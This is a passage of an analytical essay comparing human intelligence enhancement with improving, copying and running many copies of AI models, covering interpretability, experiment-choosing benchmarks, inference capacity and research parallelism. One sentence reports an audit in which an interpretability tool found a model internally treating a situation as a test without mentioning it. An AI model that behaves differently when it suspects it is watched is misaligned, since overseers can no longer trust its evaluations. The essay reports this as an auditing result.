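Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's survey includes rates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, though the speech figure comes from a different way of measuring information. Even a true limit of 50 bits per second would be 20,000 times lower than a megabit per second.

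A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates how much information it takes to describe a person's posture. With 14 groups of joints, ten possible positions for each and ten updates per second, the answer is

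14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s.

Angle runs Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in faster implants. His figure of 465 bits per second is an upper limit, because joints move together and a leg's current position largely predicts where it will be a tenth of a second later. He argues that people want to see and move for themselves, even if a few spoken commands to a robot would achieve the same result, not that they can think at that rate. That is a good argument for better implants for disabled people, but it gives no reason to expect faster thought.

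Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that plans or meanings may form inside the brain faster than people can express them, since all the measurements rely on ordinary behaviour. He doubts that they form thousands of times faster. When someone turns a Rubik's cube, they consciously decide only which face to turn, and the spinal cord, practised movements and sense of touch take care of the details. An implant could carry out that decision faster, but the person would still have to make it.

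The estimate also measures speed, not quality. A grandmaster and a beginner choosing among the same chess moves at the same pace produce about the same number of bits, although the grandmaster's moves are far better. So the limit is evidence against the idea that a faster connection would make people think faster, but it does not rule out better thinking at 10 bits per second. A researcher's best idea of the year might take only a few hundred bits to write down.

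### From restoring speech to improving thought

A speech implant works because the user's brain has already formed the sentence and sent commands to the muscles. The implant carries the message past the damaged nerves. Nobody knows what signals engineers would need to add to a healthy brain to improve the thought itself.

More electrodes still help with reading signals. Angle compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture even though a number plate contains only a few characters. But Jiang points out that a decoder reading more of the brain might pick up words a person is reading, imagining or deliberately holding back. The person then has to confirm which words to send, which takes time.

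Writing a skill into the brain is harder still. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, which developed through years of practice with a different body from the first pianist's. He thinks implants could speed up learning by giving better feedback, and he leaves aside whether they could one day deliver facts or abstract ideas.

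Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests connecting brain tissue to more brain tissue, which would avoid the need to understand the brain's signals. Electrodes in several areas could exchange signals by wire, and the neurons might learn to use the new connections. He estimates that a large gain in problem-solving would take more than a million connections, but present implants provide fewer than 10,000. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so adding more is dangerous. Linking two people's brains might take about a hundred times fewer connections, but he isn't sure that it would make the pair much better at difficult problems than talking does.

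He also considers editing the genes in an adult's brain cells. His optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, far more than any drug provides, but nobody has yet shown any gain from this method. Gene editors would have to reach a huge number of cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the genes that shape intelligence act in childhood. *FAQ*, a 2026 essay in favour of germline engineering, adds that adult brains have already pruned many of their connections and lost some of the processes that correct disturbances during development. It also argues that adult methods could take decades to develop because experiments are slow.

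### AI as an enhancement

Adults can already use AI as a powerful enhancement without surgery. A language model can find a paper, check a calculation or write a program for someone who couldn't have done so alone. If notebooks and search engines count as extensions of the mind, AI does too, and it lets people do more than any pill can. Paradromics wants to combine AI with brain implants. When it announced that the first person with its implant had spoken in her own words, it also predicted that users would be able to query and control AI models more effectively.

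A person with an AI tool is still limited by the parts of the work that the person has to do. Suppose an AI system can take over 80% of an engineer's work and does it *s* times as fast as she would. If the engineer does the remaining 20% at her usual speed, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*s*).

An AI system ten times as fast as she is makes the job go 3.6 times as fast, and a system 100 times as fast makes it go 4.8 times as fast. The job can't go more than 5 times as fast, however fast the system is, because she still has to understand the problem, read the results and decide what to do next.

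Enhancing the engineer would then be more useful than before. When her share of the work takes up nearly all the time, a drug that made her 10% faster would speed up the whole job by nearly 10%. But the factor could rise far above 5 only if the AI system took over more of her share. If it could do 98% of the work, the limit would rise to 50, and the extra gain would come from progress in AI.

Her advantage over an AI system working alone therefore lasts only while she contributes something it can't do as well. In chess, for example, a strong player using a chess program could beat the same program playing alone for some years after computers began to beat the world champion. The programs kept improving, and eventually a player who overruled the computer was usually making a mistake.

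## Changing a mind and testing the change

Adult enhancement is slow partly because nobody knows what to change in a healthy brain. The researcher Max Daniel suspected that an advanced AI system wouldn't know what to change in itself either. He was criticising the argument that advanced AI will improve itself much more easily than people can improve themselves, because modifying code is much easier than brain surgery. He wasn't sure anyone had made the argument in this form, but he worried that people sometimes relied on it without noticing.

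Daniel pointed out that moving matter around on a hard disk is not obviously easier than moving it around in a brain. Code is easy to change because programmers can write a line such as "sort this list" and leave the rest to layers of software such as compilers. He argued that people managed to build those layers because ordinary programs are very simple compared with human minds. An AI system as complex as a brain would be trying to edit something as complex as itself, so it might find its own workings as hard to edit as people find theirs.

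This is a better argument for parity per step than Caplan's or Chiang's because it gives a reason why machines in particular should be hard to improve. It assumes that how hard a mind is to edit depends on how complex it is relative to the editor, whatever it is made of, and that improving a mind means editing its workings with some idea of what they do.

One person who replied to Daniel split complexity into size, understandability and ease of copying. Size alone seemed unimportant to them, and they thought an AI system would probably stay easier to understand than a brain, because its developers would at least know the fairly simple procedure that trained it. Daniel answered that knowing the procedure might not be enough to understand what happens when the system thinks. Someone can know a lot about child development, genes and schooling without knowing how to make a particular change to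 an adult brain.

Daniel accepted that copying was a real difference, though he thought it pointed to a sudden growth in the number of AI systems more than to self-improvement. One reader replied that copies also let developers test many small changes at once, each on a different copy. Another added that developers can adjust the settings of a training run even if they can't see inside the result. Societies can also adjust how they raise children, but they wait about 20 years for the outcome. Daniel called this a fair point and concluded that the argument depends on how soon feedback arrives. He still thought AI could lose the advantage if its thinking were even harder to interpret than a person's, or if some abilities improved only through slow contact with the real world.

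He also agreed that comparing minds on separate dimensions is more useful than arguing about complexity in general. Five of them matter here.

| | Adult brain | Embryo's genome | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | A small share of neurons, through skull or bloodstream | All the DNA, from a few cells | Every weight, exactly |
| Understanding | Poor | Statistical links between variants and test scores | Partial, and improving |
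| Cost of one experiment | A trial with volunteers | A child's upbringing, unless existing people supply the answer | From a few dollars to many millions |
| Time until the result | Months or years | About 20 years, with the same exception | Hours to months |
| Undoing a mistake | Often possible with drugs, rarely with surgery | Impossible after birth | Restore a saved copy |

### What researchers can see inside a model

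Access is the clearest difference between changing an AI model and changing a human brain. A developer can read every number a model computes while it answers a question, and can change any of them. The speech implant in Card and colleagues' study had 256 electrodes, in a brain with roughly 86 billion neurons.

Knowing what the numbers mean is harder. This is the subject of interpretability, and much of the field's recent work concerns a model's artificial neurons, small units that each combine many inputs into one output. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since become much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, if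 positive and negative outputs count separately. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have expanded from one thing to related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but his colleagues have tested part of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another open model. Using only a neuron's description, a second AI system was 95% accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

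Such results need careful checking. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Testing whether a description of a neuron predicts when it will fire is a partial safeguard, because a description that merely sounds good should fail the test.

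Daniel's worry about complexity also has some support. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons a model has to keep active on each piece of text to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The number of neurons to understand therefore grew about twentyfold, while the number of weights grew 100-fold.

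Two leading interpretability teams have given up full understanding of AI models as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

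One newer tool tries to put a model's internal state into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the state in text and another to reconstruct the state from the description. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training rewards informative ones. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The tool is valuable for finding bad behaviour, but making a model better at mathematics by reading and rewriting its neurons would take much more understanding than the tool provides.

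### Improving a model without understanding it

The best answer to Daniel is that developers can improve a model without knowing what each weight does, because the training algorithm sets the weights. They can change something about how a model learns, train a copy, measure the result and keep the change if it helped.

*AI self-improvement is possible* lists five ways for one system to manage another network. It can:

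- adjust settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the weights;
- change how parts of the network connect;
- change what the network learns to imitate;
- write the weights directly;
- attach tools such as a database.

Writing the weights directly is the method closest to brain surgery, and the essay concedes that it has been hard to get working well. Distillation is a good example of changing what a network imitates. A small network learns to copy the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible answer. The larger network's second and third choices are informative because some wrong answers are closer to right than others. Distillation works even if nobody can explain how the larger network got its probabilities.

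Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 plausible changes improves a mind and nobody can tell in advance which. If testing a change on a copy of a model costs $300, developers will spend an average of $15,000 for each success. If testing a treatment on volunteers takes a year and costs $1 million, researchers will spend an average of $50 million for each success, and they will need 50 groups of volunteers to finish within a year. Even if the two minds were equally complex and equally poorly understood, the same improvement would take far more effort in the human case, so parity per step would be false.

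The essay also argues that children already improve their own minds without understanding them. Humans grow up much more slowly than most animals and take longer to learn to walk. The essay attributes this to a child's simple early mental systems building and training better ones. One commenter suggested instead that humans start slowly because a baby born with a much larger brain would probably kill its mother. This objection weakens the argument about children, but it doesn't affect the point that developers succeed through trial and error.

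Trial and error does need a reliable measure of success. It also becomes expensive if the person or system in charge chooses experiments badly.

### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI systems can choose experiments well. It used eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test could only describe experiments and interpret the reports that came back. A separate AI programmer, the same in every attempt, ran the experiments on a single H100, a chip common in AI research. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time.

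The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts used the same AI programmer but designed and interpreted their experiments without AI help. The researchers compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If that attempt took 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model got a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of experts' salaries. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result. Their final scores have risen more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months with no sign of speeding up.

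Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so the result is little evidence about whether models or people are more original. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% modified an existing method.

Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This is a serious weakness in trial-and-error research, because if a researcher tests 50 useless changes once each, the luckiest will look more than two standard deviations better than it is.

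Each of the eight tasks also came with a quick, accurate score, which many real research problems lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically firm, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too.

Deciding what to study is an example. Anthropic built a separate test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers, and estimated that other human researchers would agree with those preferences only 77% of the time. To avoid relying on opinions, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked models to propose research based on papers available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched human researchers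 on broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This test is imperfect because a good idea that nobody pursued would count against a model. Still, the results suggest that AI is better at choosing experiments for a fixed problem than at choosing the problem.

### When small experiments mislead

All the *TasteVal* experiments fitted on one chip. Training a leading model from the beginning is a different undertaking. Suppose it takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones per second. The run then needs

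10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours.

Testing one change this way costs about $17 million at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used, $2.50 per chip-hour, and takes about four weeks on 10,000 chips. Testing 50 changes would cost more than $850 million.

Developers therefore test most changes on small models, but the results can mislead them. For example, method A might give a small model an error rate of 20%, which falls by a tenth with every tenfold increase in computing power, while method B starts at 24% but its error rate falls by a fifth each time. A does better on the small model, but with 100 times the computing power B is slightly better, at 15.4% against 16.2%, and with 100,000 times it is far better, at 7.9% against 11.8%. Developers can guard against this by testing at several sizes and extrapolating, but the trend may change beyond the largest size they tested.

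The cost of full-sized training runs makes models' advantage over brains smaller, especially if computing power for experiments turns out to limit AI progress as a whole. But models are still easier to change and test, because developers can make many improvements by training an existing model further, and even a four-week run produces results sooner than most trials of adult enhancement would.

### Going back

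If a change makes a model worse, its developer can delete the new weights and restore the old ones, recovering an identical model. This doesn't undo anything the faulty model did in the meantime or recall weights that someone has already published. The developer also has to notice the fault, which is one reason tools for auditing models matter.

Editing something out of a model is less reliable than restoring an earlier copy. Shone and Dunlap studied methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about computer security (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). Most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If every saved copy contains the knowledge, the developer may have to train a new model to get rid of it.

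Nobody can save a copy of a brain and restore it if a change goes wrong. Someone who takes a pill can usually stop, but removing an implant doesn't restore the neurons it killed, and a gene edited in millions of brain cells would be very hard to change back. A person also has to live with the results of a failed experiment. Developers can test 50 altered copies of an AI and discard the 49 bad ones, but no ethics committee would let doctors try a treatment on 50 volunteers if they expected it to go badly for 49 of them.

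### The experiment that nature has already run

Biology has one large advantage of its own, as Benson-Tilsen describes in *FAQ*, because billions of people already carry different combinations of genetic variants. Researchers can therefore find out which variants are associated with higher intelligence without altering anyone. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so comparing siblings is rather like reading the results of a randomised trial that began decades ago.

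In practice, researchers can learn only from people who have given DNA and taken a test, such as UK Biobank's volunteers. Their data still made embryo selection much less risky for the first children born through it than a new brain implant is for its first users.

Adult methods have no comparable body of evidence, because people aren't born with changes like a million extra electronic connections between brain areas. The closest evidence is research on schooling, most of which concerns children and teenagers. Benson-Tilsen points out that someone who tries a new treatment on one volunteer and waits a year has a single data point. That result may be unreliable, because people get better at intelligence tests with practice. A treatment that worked might also take years to show its full effect, as the person developed new ways of thinking. Animal testing can help establish that a treatment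 is safe, but no good measure of animal intelligence carries over to people.

He concludes that germline methods probably don't need a full test from embryo to adult. The remaining problems are mostly in stem cell biology, where experiments give quicker answers and researchers can do much of the work in animals. He is probably right about the genetics when a couple chooses among their own embryos, because the children would fall within the range that researchers have already observed. After ten rounds of selection, the children would fall outside that range, and the first of them would be the first test of the result.

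## Copying a trained mind and running many copies

When a change to a model works, the developer can copy the improved model, with all it has learned, for little more than the cost of the hardware that runs the copy. No method of enhancing people can copy what a person has learned, so even a child born after ten rounds of embryo selection would have to learn to read.

### Weights, working states and pooled learning

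Copying a model's weights means copying a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a connection that carries 100 gigabits per second can move it in less than three minutes. Whoever receives the file has everything the model learned in months of training, which is why developers worry about theft.

Information about the job a model is currently doing is in the text it is working from, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and its own notes, rather than in its weights. Operators can copy this working state as well. If an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks using tools) spends six hours studying a company's software, its operator can save the state and start 50 copies from it, each trying a different repair. A company that wanted 50 engineers to know the software equally well would have to pay each of them to study it.

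Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a proposal by Carl Shulman for employing uploads, which are simulations of particular human brains. An employer could save a copy of an uploaded worker in a rested and motivated state, and return to that copy whenever the worker began to tire. Language models have a milder version of this problem, because they often do worse as the text they are working from gets longer, and restarting from a saved state helps them too.

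Copies of a model can also combine what they have learned separately. They all have the same weights, so a change in the weights that helps one copy can help the rest. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that this gives digital minds a great advantage over brains. A person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between their neurons, and those strengths would be useless in another brain, which has different neurons and connections. People therefore pass on knowledge by talking, writing and demonstrating, and each learner's brain has to find its own way of doing the same thing.

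In large training runs, developers put copies of the model on different groups of chips and give each copy different text. Each copy calculates how its weights should shift to improve its predictions. The system averages these shifts, applies the average to every copy and repeats the process. Every copy learns from all the text, although it has processed only a small part of it. If the shift for each weight takes 16 bits, copies of a trillion-weight model exchange 16 trillion bits in every round. A person who talks for an hour conveys about 47,000 bits, at the 13 bits per second of natural conversation. Most of the 16 trillion bits carry very little knowledge, but the gap is so large that the copies still share far more than the speaker does.

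Pooling works because the copies keep exchanging the changes to their weights. If two copies train separately for a long time, their weights diverge, and averaging them can produce a model worse than either. Pooling also happens only during training, and a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is at work. If one copy then discovers a fault in a customer's database, the others will know about it only if it leaves a note and they read it, as people do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that AI systems could accumulate knowledge much faster than people if millions of copies learned on the job and shared the results. Hinton's argument therefore already holds for training, but it is still mostly a prediction about models at work.

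Sotala also imagines copying only part of a mind. A digital mind that had mastered a skill could package it as a module and give it to all the others. This depends on whether a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind. Developers distribute small files of weight changes that give a model a particular skill or style, but each file works properly only with the model it was trained on.

### One training run or a million childhoods

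Every new expert needs decades of upbringing and schooling. Sotala cites a 2010 American estimate that raising a child for 18 years costs $216,000 to $252,000. A textbook can spread some of the cost of teaching over a million students, but each student still has to study it.

A developer pays for training once. If a training run costs $1 billion and the developer runs a million copies, training costs $1,000 per copy. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that developers can therefore justify spending far more to train one model than anyone could spend to educate one person.

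Further training benefits every copy, and this leads to increasing returns. Twice as many copies of a model should produce twice as much, so output is proportional to the computing power that runs them. Developers can also trade one kind of computing for the other, because a model with more training can often do the same work with less computation at the time of use. If ten times as much training saves a factor of 10ᶜ at inference, then

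output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)ᶜ.

Epoch AI's earlier research suggested that *c* is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, a developer with twice the hardware could double both training and inference compute and get 2 × 2 = 4 times the output. Twice as many workers with the same education would only double output, unless some of them invented better technology. The trade-off between training and inference usually holds only across a few orders of magnitude, so these returns can't keep increasing forever.

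Improvements also spread differently in digital and human populations. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an operator can delete an old digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully trained copy of the newest version. A population of copies could change over within days. A better polygenic score does nothing for people who have already been born, and replacing them would take most of a century. A cheap and effective pill could reach adults much sooner, but it would spread only the improvement, not the knowledge of the best person who took it.

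### How many copies the training hardware can run

The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards. The number of copies they can run follows from two rules of thumb about tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to shift the weights costs roughly 4 more. If a model with *N* weights trains on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, the hardware performs 6*ND*/*T* operations per second. At 2*N* operations per token, it can then generate

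(6*ND*/*T*) / 2*N* = 3*D*/*T* tokens per second.

The size of the model cancels out. This also holds for the many large models that use only some of their weights for each token, because both rules then count only the weights in use.

Suppose training takes 30 trillion tokens and 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The hardware can then generate

3 × 30 × 10¹² / (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 10 million tokens per second.

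That is enough for about a million streams of 10 tokens per second. Each stream counts as a copy here because it is a separate line of work, although one group of chips can serve many streams from a single set of weights. Ten tokens per second is close to the pace of human thought. Epoch AI assumes people think at about 380 words per minute, which is 8.3 tokens per second, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Each copy can run much faster, but then fewer can run at once.

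A million is too many, because chips run a model less efficiently than they train it. In training, a chip can process all the tokens of a text together, since the text already exists. A running model must finish one token before starting the next, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Serving many streams together reduces this waste, but each stream's working state also takes up memory. Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 5% to 30% of their maximum speed at inference. If they reach 40% in training, the million streams fall to between 130,000 and 780,000. Operators can recover part of the loss by using less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster.

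A stream running at human pace may not do as much work as a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has timed skilled people on software tasks. On tasks that took people an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, so matching an eight-hour day would take between 800,000 and 8 million. A stream running day and night at 10 tokens per second would produce 864,000, enough for between about a tenth of a person's daily work and slightly more than all of it. On these assumptions, the training hardware could replace between 14,000 and 840,000 people on tasks that the model can do.

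Published estimates cover a similarly wide range. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run roughly 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing 10 words per second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected that the hardware used to train a future model could run millions of copies of it.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers". It calculated that OpenAI's inference hardware could produce between 10 and 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day, and it estimated a daily output of about 20 trillion from the number of messages that people exchanged with ChatGPT. Using a figure of 19 trillion, Epoch AI got about 80 million workers if a model's token is worth as much as a person's, and 2.4 to 24 million based on METR's tasks. The final 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million, so the estimate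 of 7 million is little more than an order-of-magnitude figure. Seven million is small compared with the world's workforce but hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who then worked at the leading AI laboratories.

Hardware has grown quickly since. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many chips the world's manufacturers could build with the fast memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, and how many agents each chip could run. For the most capable models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million agents at once, which would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. These are totals for the whole industry, and not every chip will be in use by the end of 2027. Capacity can also rise without more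 chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Developers can use this capacity to get better work instead of running more copies. A model often gives a better answer if it generates more text first. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same hardware can work on only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Li and Bye point out that their comparison with full-time employees counts only hours, and that the quality of agents' work varies.

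### Why a million researchers are not a million times faster

A million copies of a trained AI can answer a million customers, because each customer needs a separate answer. Copies are less useful in research if they duplicate each other's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can at least make twice as much of everything, but if two research teams do the same work, the second team's paper is worth almost nothing.

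Economists represent this with the duplication penalty, λ. If *R* is the amount of research going on at one time, then

speed of progress ∝ *R*^λ,

where λ is greater than 0 and at most 1. A lower λ means more duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The table shows how much faster progress would be with more researchers, for some possible values of λ.

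| Increase in researchers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 178 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32 |

Nobody knows which column is right. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that historical data reveal λ only in combination with other quantities, such as how quickly ideas become harder to find. If a field hires more people and progress barely speeds up, the new people may be duplicating one another's work, or the easy discoveries may have run out. To distinguish these explanations, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and comparing how far each group gets in a fixed time.

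He also doubts that any fixed λ could hold for very large numbers. Even with λ at 0.25, enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. In a training run, some calculations have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without shortening any of them. Developers can't avoid the wait by trying every possible version of a model at once, because a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions even if each weight could take only two values.

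The arithmetic that limited the engineer with an AI tool, known as Amdahl's law, also limits a project that many copies share. If 99% of a project can be divided, a million copies finish it almost 100 times as fast as one copy, and a billion copies are hardly any faster, as Sotala notes. Sotala also cites the reply that people with more computers often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner, and that the part that can be divided usually grows with the problem. A developer with a million copies could likewise run 1,000 projects with 1,000 copies each.

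*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues for expecting more from a large workforce. It describes an imaginary AI company with the same total computing power as today's laboratories but far fewer researchers and much less time. Someone who expects that company to make much less progress should expect a company with a very large number of fast automated researchers to make correspondingly more. This is a good argument against the view that extra researchers would add nothing, as is the fact that companies pay very high salaries to hire a few more. But the comparison is between thousands of researchers and hundreds, which is weak evidence about millions, and the post discusses reasons why the slow company and the automated one might differ.

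### Shared blind spots and coordination

Copies are likely to duplicate each other's work more than people do. Trammell thinks that the biases of AI models are highly correlated across instances, and that this is a severe limitation. He argues that a hundred copies, each as clever as Einstein, might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than two physicists who thought as differently as Einstein and Niels Bohr.

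Trammell gives no measurements, but arithmetic shows why correlation could matter so much. Suppose *n* copies estimate the same quantity, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

copies with unrelated errors. If ρ is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones and a million are worth 5. Searching for an idea can be worse still. If each of 1,000 researchers independently has a 1% chance of noticing something, it is almost certain that at least one will. If their training has given all 1,000 the same blind spot, none of them will.

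Copies of a model differ in practice. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and an operator can give the copies different instructions, documents and tools. A company can also mix models from several developers. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. For now, diversity is an advantage of human teams. Two people with the same IQ have usually had different parents, teachers and failures, and a few enhanced researchers might notice mistakes that a million copies had all made.

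The similarity that leads copies to make the same mistakes also makes them easier to coordinate. According to Sotala, people often misunderstand one another because they use the same words for different concepts, which copies of one mind would rarely do. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge of a project, without years of education or weeks of introduction. People in large groups are tempted to let others do the work. Sotala suggests that designers could create minds without any self-interest, and that copies with a single goal would have no reason to cheat one another. Trammell adds that, unlike a human researcher, an AI model presumably won't leave to found a competitor.

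Coordinating many copies still takes time and effort. Suppose each of 1,000 agents writes a 500-word report every hour and reads all the others. Each agent would have to read about half a million words an hour, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. The usual remedy is a hierarchy in which managers read the reports and pass on what matters, but managers leave things out and make mistakes. Trammell expects a single large increase in how many researchers can usefully work together when automated researchers replace human ones, but expects the number to remain limited at any given time. Better ways of organising agents can raise that limit, but finding them also takes research.

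### What the average copy cannot do

The most common economic models of research add everyone's effort together, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the models of research were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. The students could write more code than he could, but adding 10,000 more of them wouldn't help if none of them could tell which experiment is worth running.

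Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and asks what share of them AI can do. If AI does some tasks and *L* people do the rest, unlimited copies can at most raise research output to that of

*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

people working without AI. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is 0, nothing makes up for a missing task. When AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies then only double output, because the people can concentrate on the other half. At 90% they multiply it by 10. Tadepalli's preferred value for σ, 0.61, gives about 6 and 370 instead. The value of σ is very uncertain, but with any value in his range, from 0 to 0.83, unlimited copies of a model that can do half the work achieve far less than moderately many copies of a model that can do nearly all of it.

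However, many attempts can make up for a lack of talent when right answers are easy to recognise. If a student has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem, a million independent attempts should produce about 100 solutions. Those solutions are as good as a genius's, but finding them among the 999,900 wrong answers requires an automatic check.

### Two very large proofs

Mathematics has such a check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems can formalise a proof, writing it out in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to verify every step. In 2026, teams of AI agents used formalisation to check two of the longest and most difficult proofs in mathematics.

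One is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, or about 1.8 million lines a day.

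The agents started with the published proof and a blueprint that divided it into parts. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) describes 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, some for mathematics and some for engineering.

Huxiu also reports that the agents found 34 serious errors in the published arguments. The most important was a false key claim in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The repair needed a new theorem, which came out of work with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the leading specialists in the classification. So the project went beyond translation, but its hardest step still involved human experts.

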